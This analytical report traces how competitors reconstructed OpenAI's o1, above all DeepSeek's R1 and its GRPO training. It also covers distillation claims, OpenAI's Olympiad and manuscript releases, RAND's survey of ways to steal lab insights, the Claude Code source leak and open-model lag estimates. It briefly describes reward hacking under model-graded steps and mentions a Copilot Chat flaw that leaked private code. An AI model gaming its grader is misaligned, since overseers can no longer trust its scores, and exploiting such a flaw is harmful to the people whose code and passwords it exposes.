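In *Scaling of Search and Learning* (December 2024), Zeng, Cheng and colleagues set out a four-part roadmap for reproducing o1. Developers first give a language model some human-like reasoning habits, then design rewards, use search to find good solutions, and train the model on what the search found. Zeng and colleagues recommend turning the single reward for a right answer into a reward for each step where possible. They treated o1's thinking as a form of search because search keeps improving with more computing power and had succeeded in AlphaGo.

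The roadmap correctly put reinforcement learning at the centre, but OpenAI had already announced that. Its case for search depended on an analogy with a different system, and nothing in OpenAI's post confirmed it. The roadmap also covered so many options that it was bound to contain much of the right answer. For example, it included rewards based directly on whether the result was correct, which DeepSeek turned out to be using. An engineer could have used the roadmap to plan a series of experiments, but not to tell which options OpenAI had chosen.

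The Shanghai team had meanwhile found an easier way to get o1's results. The project's second report, *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), described sending difficult problems to o1 and training a 72-billion-parameter model on tens of thousands of o1's long answers. This model solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini, a smaller model in the same series. The one-problem lead over o1-preview could easily be luck, but the team had at least matched o1-preview's score in about ten weeks.

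Huang and colleagues were uneasy about this success. They believed that many of the groups claiming to have replicated o1 had also used distillation without saying so, and warned that researchers who relied on it would stop developing new techniques. Their team had set out to discover how OpenAI trained o1, but reached a similar score without finding out.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, contains the main idea. DeepSeek began with V3 Base, a large language model trained only to predict text, and showed it no worked examples of reasoning. It instructed the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, in separate marked sections.

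The model then attempted each problem several times. If the problem was to find the remainder when 2¹⁰ is divided by 7, the model might write eight complete answers, each with its own reasoning. A program compared the final answers with the known solution, 2, and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the program could run the code. The model also earned a reward for following the required format, but nothing judged the quality of its reasoning.

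The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make each token of the right answers more likely and each token of the wrong ones less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment so that one lucky group can't change the model too much. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

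An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that this is especially difficult when the reasoning is long, because the model may later correct what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

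During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. When it answered each problem 16 times and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and explore alternatives. It also suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek had not rewarded any of these habits directly. They presumably spread because attempts that included them were more likely to end in a right answer.

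R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. To make the final R1, DeepSeek added training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, more reinforcement learning, a round of training on selected answers and other text, and a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness. Guo and colleagues give scores for each stage. AlpacaEval, in the last column, uses everyday requests and measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

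| Stage | 2024 AIME | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| After the readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After more reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| After the selected answers and other text | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The readable examples made the model worse at mathematics, and it needed most of the later training to recover. Those stages turned R1 into a useful product, but R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability, so someone who wanted to understand the idea could have ignored most of the pipeline.

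### Why search and step-grading did not work for DeepSeek

DeepSeek had also tried the two methods that outsiders most often proposed. According to the supplement, step-grading had three problems. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because grading by people is slow and grading by models is unreliable. And when a model does the grading, the model in training learns to write steps that score well whether or not they help, which researchers call reward hacking.

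Tree search had too many possible continuations to explore. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 900 possible sequences of two moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible sequences of two tokens. DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, but the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a second model to estimate how promising each partial answer was, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that was good enough.

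DeepSeek added that these failures did not prove the methods could never work. It had found step-grading useful for choosing the best of several finished answers, and tree search could improve a model's answers after training. OpenAI may have made one of these methods work, in which case the outsiders' guesses in 2024 were better than R1's results suggest. If it did not, they inferred a mechanism from behaviour that a simpler one could also produce. A model that writes one token after another can produce a trace that reads like a tree search if it has learned that switching approaches sometimes helps.

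The size of the starting model mattered too. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers became longer and more repetitive, but neither model improved meaningfully on the AIME. The method clearly worked only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. A university group could therefore have guessed the right method in October 2024, tested it on a small model it could afford, and given it up.

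### Explaining the four-month gap

DeepSeek followed o1 sooner than the release date of the full R1 suggests. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that a smaller preview version of R1 came out in November 2024, less than twelve weeks after o1. Huang and colleagues' report from that month already lists DeepSeek and Moonshot among the groups claiming to have replicated o1.

OpenAI's hints could account for some of this speed. Competitors learned from its post that reinforcement learning on reasoning traces worked, and that more computing kept improving the results. A laboratory that had been dividing its effort between larger models, better data and reinforcement learning now knew to concentrate on the last. But OpenAI did not identify its method. Qin, Zeng and their colleagues had the same information and favoured search or step-grading, and DeepSeek wrote that AlphaGo had inspired its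 own attempt at tree search. DeepSeek apparently had much the same list of candidates as everyone else, and chose between them by running experiments that few others could afford.

DeepSeek had also done much of the work already. Zhihong Shao, who also worked on R1, and several colleagues had proposed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power, in 2024. DeepSeek was building V3 Base anyway. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had published STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning traces that lead to correct answers. R1-Zero combined these ingredients in a new way and on a larger scale, so a laboratory with DeepSeek's experience could plausibly have reached it without help from OpenAI.

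One experiment in the supplement might show that DeepSeek had the essential idea before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had released that August. The resulting model solved 22.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own finished version. The sentence that gives the timing is ambiguous. It could mean that DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1 was announced, or only that the Qwen model was older than o1. The results also include the 2025 AIME, which students took in February 2025, so at least some of the testing took place after the announcement.

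OpenAI and President Trump's top AI adviser both suggested a third explanation, that DeepSeek had copied ChatGPT, though neither had disclosed specific evidence, according to AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025). The adviser said DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's model, Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*.

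DeepSeek answered the accusation when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, it told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the paper's supplement, DeepSeek said that V3 Base had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. It conceded that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 Base may have learned from them indirectly, but said it had not added such answers on purpose.

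Outsiders can't check this, because DeepSeek has not published the training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* pairs the statement about web pages and e-books with another in which DeepSeek says it obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under contract. It is unclear from the documents whether the two statements refer to different models or stages of training.

There are better reasons to doubt that copying was essential. R1-Zero received no examples of reasoning after its initial training, so any copied material could only have come through V3 Base, which solved just 15.6 per cent of the AIME problems before reinforcement learning began. The Qwen experiment succeeded with a model too old to have been trained on o1's output. OpenAI was also hiding o1's full traces from customers. The Shanghai team's student model, which was trained on o1's answers, scored 43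 per cent on the AIME, far below R1.

The best independent evidence comes from other laboratories that have tried DeepSeek's training method. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't completely rule out that R1 had used OpenAI's examples, but that the replication attempts suggested the method could work without them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found DeepSeek's denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

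DeepSeek's earlier work and OpenAI's hints are therefore enough, together, to explain R1. Copied answers may have helped a little, perhaps by making V3 Base a better starting point, but they explain the imitations that Huang and colleagues complained about much better than they explain R1.

None of this shows that DeepSeek trained R1 the way OpenAI trained o1. OpenAI has not published its method, so outsiders cannot compare the two step by step. DeepSeek gives o1's score on the 2024 AIME as 79.2 per cent, almost identical to R1's, but different training methods could easily produce similar scores. DeepSeek did find a way to train a reasoning model, which was as useful to a competitor as finding OpenAI's. Unlike the groups that had copied o1's answers, DeepSeek also understood its method well enough to apply it to new models.

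### Knowing that it can be done

Competitors would have learned even from a post with no technical content that a language model could reach 74 per cent on the AIME. Qin and colleagues said they were in much the same position, knowing that o1 existed and what OpenAI claimed about it, but not how OpenAI had built it.

Knowing that an approach has worked is most valuable to someone whose experiments are failing. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that any form of reinforcement learning can produce a strong reasoning model. If it can, each version the laboratory tries has a 20 per cent chance of working. After five failures, the laboratory should lower its 25 per cent estimate to about 10 per cent, because five failures are more likely if the whole idea doesn't work. The sixth attempt then has only a 2 per cent chance of success, and a sensible manager might cancel it.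 If a competitor has already shown that the idea works, the sixth attempt still has a 20 per cent chance.

DeepSeek was in a similar position. Reinforcement learning had failed on two small models, and both step-grading and tree search had disappointed. After o1, DeepSeek could be confident that some version would work, which made it easier to justify a run on a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek says that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for V3 Base, which is cheap by the industry's standards. But before o1 came out in September 2024, even that might have seemed too much to spend on a method that had failed several times. DeepSeek hasn't said when each failure happened, so some may have come after o1's release.

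Knowing that it could be done probably explains why so many groups started at once and kept going. It doesn't explain why DeepSeek got so much further than the others, since they all knew the same thing. DeepSeek had a large model of its own, a suitable algorithm and the engineers to run it. No one can say how many of the four months the announcement saved, because OpenAI revealed in the same post that o1 worked and that reinforcement learning was the reason. If the Qwen experiment did come before o1, the announcement may have saved only a few weeks, but if DeepSeek began in earnest in September, it may have saved a year or more of work on other ideas.

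### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

OpenAI revealed less in July 2025, when it announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Three hired former medallists graded its proofs as they would a human contestant's. It worked under the competition's time limits, without the internet or any other tools.

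R1's method could not have produced this result without changes. It depends on final answers that a program can check, such as a single number, whereas an Olympiad solution is a proof that may run to several pages. DeepSeek had found that a language model could reliably judge short, well-defined answers, but this did not extend well to long pieces of writing. The mathematician Terence Tao had said a month earlier there were not enough people to grade the proofs such training would require. Prediction markets put the chance of a gold medal for AI in 2025 at under 20 per cent.

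Competitors therefore learned that the obstacle could be overcome. OpenAI's researchers also said that they had not built the model specially for the Olympiad, and that it relied on new advances in reinforcement learning and a lot of computing while answering. They said the same training system had helped produce ChatGPT Agent and a model for programming contests, but they did not say how the system rewarded a proof. The researcher Gary Marcus asked how the architecture differed from earlier models, what data OpenAI had used and what each problem cost. OpenAI did not answer these questions.

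An outsider could narrow down the possibilities a little. If the model was a general one, as OpenAI said, the company probably had some automatic way of judging long answers, since human graders would have been too slow. That conclusion is useful, but it describes the problem OpenAI had solved more than the solution. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that Google DeepMind has also reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, but nobody can tell from the medals alone whether the two companies used the same method.

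### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from another unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Outsiders had never had so much finished work from a model they could not use. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had set the model about 4,000 problems, mostly by one fixed procedure, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also released abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the groups.

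OpenAI did not name the model. It withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems, although its advisory group of mathematicians had recommended publishing such details, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes. It had said almost nothing about the training. In September it had claimed that a model solved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

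Mathematicians can confirm that a proof is correct without knowing anything about the system that found it. For some of the proofs, a computer can do most of this work, because OpenAI also wrote them in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

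But a correct proof doesn't show that the model found it alone, or how many attempts it took. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, responded that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Until then, competitors know that the theorems have proofs, but can't check how easily a machine can find them.

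If outsiders believe OpenAI, the three-hour figure is probably the most informative detail in the release. It suggests that the model does not succeed by trying a huge number of proofs for each problem. Most of its advantage would then come from training, so a competitor would do better to improve its training than to run its existing model for weeks on every problem. But the figure is an average over the results that OpenAI chose to publish, and it excludes the computing spent on the thousands of problems that led to no manuscript. The reasoning summaries may help with particular proofs, but OpenAI shortened them, so they probably omit many of the false starts that Qin and colleagues found revealing in o1's traces.

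No other laboratory appears to have reproduced the method or publicly worked it out by mid-October 2026, but that was little more than a week after the release, and even DeepSeek took two months to show a preview of R1. A few days before OpenAI's release, Meta announced that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians solve five open problems and write six papers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the mathematicians used an ordinary chat window. Meta's results suggest that a competitor was already making progress on research mathematics before it could study any of the manuscripts. They are not evidence that Meta had found OpenAI's method, because its model worked with people and on far fewer problems.

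## By what routes do AI laboratories' methods get out, and how long do leads last?

A competitor can learn a laboratory's method from someone who knows it, without having to reconstruct it from the laboratory's products. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues that RAND published in July 2026, lists the ways outsiders could obtain such knowledge without permission.

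### What there is to steal

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for example by making them more capable or cheaper to run. An insight may concern training a model, improving it afterwards or running it for customers. Weights, raw data and public knowledge don't count. The definition covers both an idea and the practical work of applying it, so a single insight might take up tens of thousands of lines of code.

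Some of the most valuable insights are much shorter. One of RAND's examples is how to divide a training budget between model size and data. The computing needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on, so the same budget could train a model with 200 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens or one with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion. Researchers found in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large and would often do better with a smaller model and more data. Establishing this took many training runs, but anyone can repeat it in a sentence. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even the central idea of the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

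They also counted knowing what doesn't work. A former DeepSeek employee, for example, could have saved a rival the effort of trying step-grading and tree search.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think that outsiders might be able to partly detect a new architecture from a model's benchmark results, outputs and response times, while a subtle training trick may leave no obvious sign. They give the concept of a reasoning model as an example of an insight that is easy to notice and reverse engineer. That is fair for the concept, but after o1's release, many people who understood it still disagreed about how to train such a model.

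### The 44 methods of attack

The list draws on published cases and the judgement of 20 experts. Ten met for two days in May 2025, and the other ten took part separately. Most were security specialists, and only one had expertise in AI research. They answered yes or no to whether attackers with given resources could use each method, and RAND converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score means that many experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it would usually succeed.

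Of the 44 methods, 38 come from an earlier RAND study of how thieves might steal weights. The other six matter more for stealing insights than weights, mostly because an insight can be small enough to see or hear. They include reading over someone's shoulder, watching a building from outside and drawing an employee out in conversation. A spy with a telescope could photograph a formula on a whiteboard, but not a file of hundreds of billions of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in 46 companies, in which testers saw sensitive information in 91 per cent of their attempts.

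RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and describes a security level for each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with a few days and up to $1,000 | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | One skilled person with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
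| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with code names, background checks, no personal devices |
| 4 | 100 people with a year and up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, shielded rooms, strict travel rules |
| 5 | 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion | No remote work, isolated buildings, possibly housing on site |

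RAND is cautious about the top level, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states.

The experts rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Even the weakest attacker could benefit from a talkative former employee or trick someone into revealing a password. These methods depend more on the laboratory's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The experts also gave high ratings, for every class of attacker, to attacks on the outside software that a laboratory uses.

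Only one of the 44 methods uses a model's ordinary answers to work out its internals. RAND calls it model extraction, and the experts in RAND's earlier study disagreed widely about how practical it was. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't mention it among the methods that were feasible for every class of attacker, but they don't publish the individual scores, so its exact rating against the human methods is unknown.

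The study covers only unauthorised access, so its list of methods leaves out reading a laboratory's papers. The ratings are good evidence that security specialists worry a great deal about staff, but weak evidence of how much a rival could lawfully learn from papers and products. They also date from 2025, before Panfilov and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning traces.

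### Sources, mistakes and departing staff

In 2023, several reports made the well-known claim that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. OpenAI had not disclosed the architecture, and the reports relied on sources rather than on tests of the model. Later methods of measuring models through an interface, such as the rank method, would not have settled the question, so readers had to decide whether to trust the sources.

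The reports also described a technique that competitors already knew, because Noam Shazeer and colleagues had published a mixture of experts for language models in 2017. If the reports were right, competitors learned that OpenAI had chosen it for its best model, which was useful evidence that the technique worked at that scale.

Anthropic accidentally exposed much more in 2026. Claude Code is a program that customers install to have Claude write and edit software. Companies usually scramble such a program's code before distributing it. But *Inside Claude Code* explains that on 30 March Anthropic published a version with a source map, a file that lets people turn the scrambled code back into the original. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that Chaofan Shou found the file and posted about it on X, and that within hours other people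 had put copies of the code on GitHub. Anthropic withdrew the package, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies.

Anthropic blamed "human error, not a security breach", and said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, points out that the release was the company's second lapse within days. Anthropic had just accidentally revealed an unreleased model called Mythos.

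According to TechSpot, the roughly 512,000 lines of code ran Claude Code's command-line interface and its orchestration layer, which coordinates the program's work. They did not include the model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would still count some of this as insight, because a better program can get more out of the same model. Competitors could now read how Anthropic's program does this instead of having to infer it, but they still had only black-box access to Claude.

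AI tools can also leak secrets. A coding assistant that can read all of a laboratory's files might suggest code from one of them to an employee who isn't allowed to open that file. Outsiders might also exploit such a tool. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract code and passwords from other people's private projects.

Staff who change jobs can take both files and knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a US indictment from February 2025 alleging that a Chinese national uploaded proprietary technical information from a large American technology company where he had worked. He had left that company to start another. An upload may leave a record that investigators can find, but a researcher who only remembers which experiments failed leaves none, and may not realise that a former employer considers the knowledge secret.

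US trade-secret law allows people to reverse engineer a product they obtained lawfully, or to discover a secret independently. A contract can still forbid reverse engineering, and a customer who agreed to such terms may be liable for breaking them.

### How far open models trail

Nobody can directly measure how long laboratories' secrets last, because laboratories don't announce when a competitor learns one. Researchers can more easily measure how long open models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones.

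Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly drew random samples of the test results and recalculated the scores. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

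The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's actual score has to be higher, with no allowance for uncertainty. For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 and come out five months earlier. Under the stricter rule, Kimi was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty ranges, roughly 148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini, overlap so much that the two might count as level under the more lenient rule.

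Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Companies also don't always release their most capable models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the lag in hacking ability. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

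AISI concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. A model may also get stuck because it can't keep a long task going, rather than because it lacks hacking skill. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

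The narrower gap might not last. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded, and AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether open models will match them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking lag of Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. The two estimates use different tests, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the gap has grown.

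Leads also vary widely around the average from one advance to another. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses a single benchmark, WeirdML. On that test, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, whereas R1 came out only four months after o1-preview. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gave a general range of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

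### Why a lag is not the lifetime of a secret

Even if open models trail by four months, secrets may last for more or less time than that. Suppose a laboratory has an idea in January and releases a model that uses it in June. One rival hears about the idea from a former employee in February, but doesn't have enough hardware to train a comparable model until October. Another never learns the idea and matches the model in October by distilling it. Both rivals are four months behind, although the first learned the secret after a month and the second still doesn't know it.

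The example also shows that Epoch AI and AISI start measuring leads late. They count from a model's release, but by then its developer may have had the idea, and even the finished model, for months.

Extra hardware can make up for missing methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival eight months behind in algorithms needs twice as much computing as the leader to match its performance, and one four months behind needs about 1.4 times as much. A company that can afford the extra chips may therefore show no lag, while a poorer one may trail by a year even if it knows all the leader's methods. Good training data can also make up for missing methods.

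Publication can also shorten a lag. After DeepSeek described how it had trained R1, other open developers could use the method. Their later models would have caught up faster even if laboratories with closed models had leaked nothing through their staff or files.

The leader also has rivals among developers that keep their weights private. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Meta's Muse Spark and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 all came out between 19 February and 16 April 2026 and scored between 155.1 and 156.6 on Epoch AI's index, so none had a large lead on these tests. The companies may have learned the same ideas from publications and each other's former staff, or had different ideas that worked equally well.

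### What secrecy costs a laboratory

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their security levels with an imaginary company. One team has a secret recipe that makes training much cheaper. Dr Chen, on another team, is choosing training data and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix. If the company takes no precautions, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a channel that dozens of employees can read. At level 2, her manager asks the recipe team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, someone with access to the recipe prepares a version without the technical details, and a monitoring system records the transfer.

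At level 5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators, a security officer reviews the answer, and two people deliver it on a storage device at an agreed place. If the answer raises another question, she presumably has to repeat the process.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that such separation is especially hard in AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from different areas. DeepSeek, for example, might have taken longer to put together the ingredients of R1-Zero if the people who knew about each one had been unable to talk freely.

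Some precautions could also interfere with the research. At level 4, a laboratory gives people slightly different versions of a training recipe so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. It must then ensure that nobody uses an altered recipe for an expensive training run. Staff with access to the most sensitive insights must disclose relationships that someone could use to pressure them, and must get permission to travel. Some researchers might prefer to work elsewhere, and those who leave take their knowledge with them.

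The experts disagreed most about measures like these. Most accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they differed over whether the benefits justified the cost for a particular company. Former intelligence specialists mostly thought physical protection such as soundproof rooms was essential against foreign states, while some experts in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the money.

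### Would tighter secrecy lengthen leads?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that leaks could wipe out advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build, though they don't say which insights laboratories should protect. *Situational Awareness* goes further and treats better security as a condition for keeping the American lead. Hanson, by contrast, argues for sharing, because a laboratory that isolates itself misses improvements it could have got from others. Secrecy inside a laboratory also means that its teams learn less from each other.

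A simple model shows when stricter secrecy would help a leading laboratory. Suppose a rival does no research of its own and gets each of the leader's ideas six months late, so it is six months of progress behind. If stricter secrecy lengthens the delay to nine months but slows the leader's research by 20 per cent, the gap grows to 9 × 0.8, or 7.2 months of progress at the leader's original speed. If it slows the research by 40 per cent, the gap shrinks to 5.4 months. In this example, the leader gains only if it loses less than a third of its speed.

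The case for secrecy is weaker if the rival can do its own research. If secrecy slows the leader by a fifth, a rival that works at 90 per cent of the leader's original speed will eventually overtake it, even if nothing leaks.

The two sides disagree partly about where rivals get their ideas. The espionage against the Manhattan Project, Mansfield's survey of companies and the experts' ratings all suggest that insiders' knowledge is very valuable to competitors. If AI laboratories mainly learn from each other's insiders, tighter security should lengthen leads. It would make much less difference if they mostly reach the same ideas independently or copy new skills by training on a product's answers. Measured lags can't show which route is most common, because each can produce the same lag.

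The dispute matters less for RAND's first two levels, which cost little and which many laboratories may already have reached. Even a small delay for rivals could justify them. The top two levels are a much bigger gamble. Secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to arrange, so a laboratory would have to start before it knew whether its secrets would last long enough to justify the effort.
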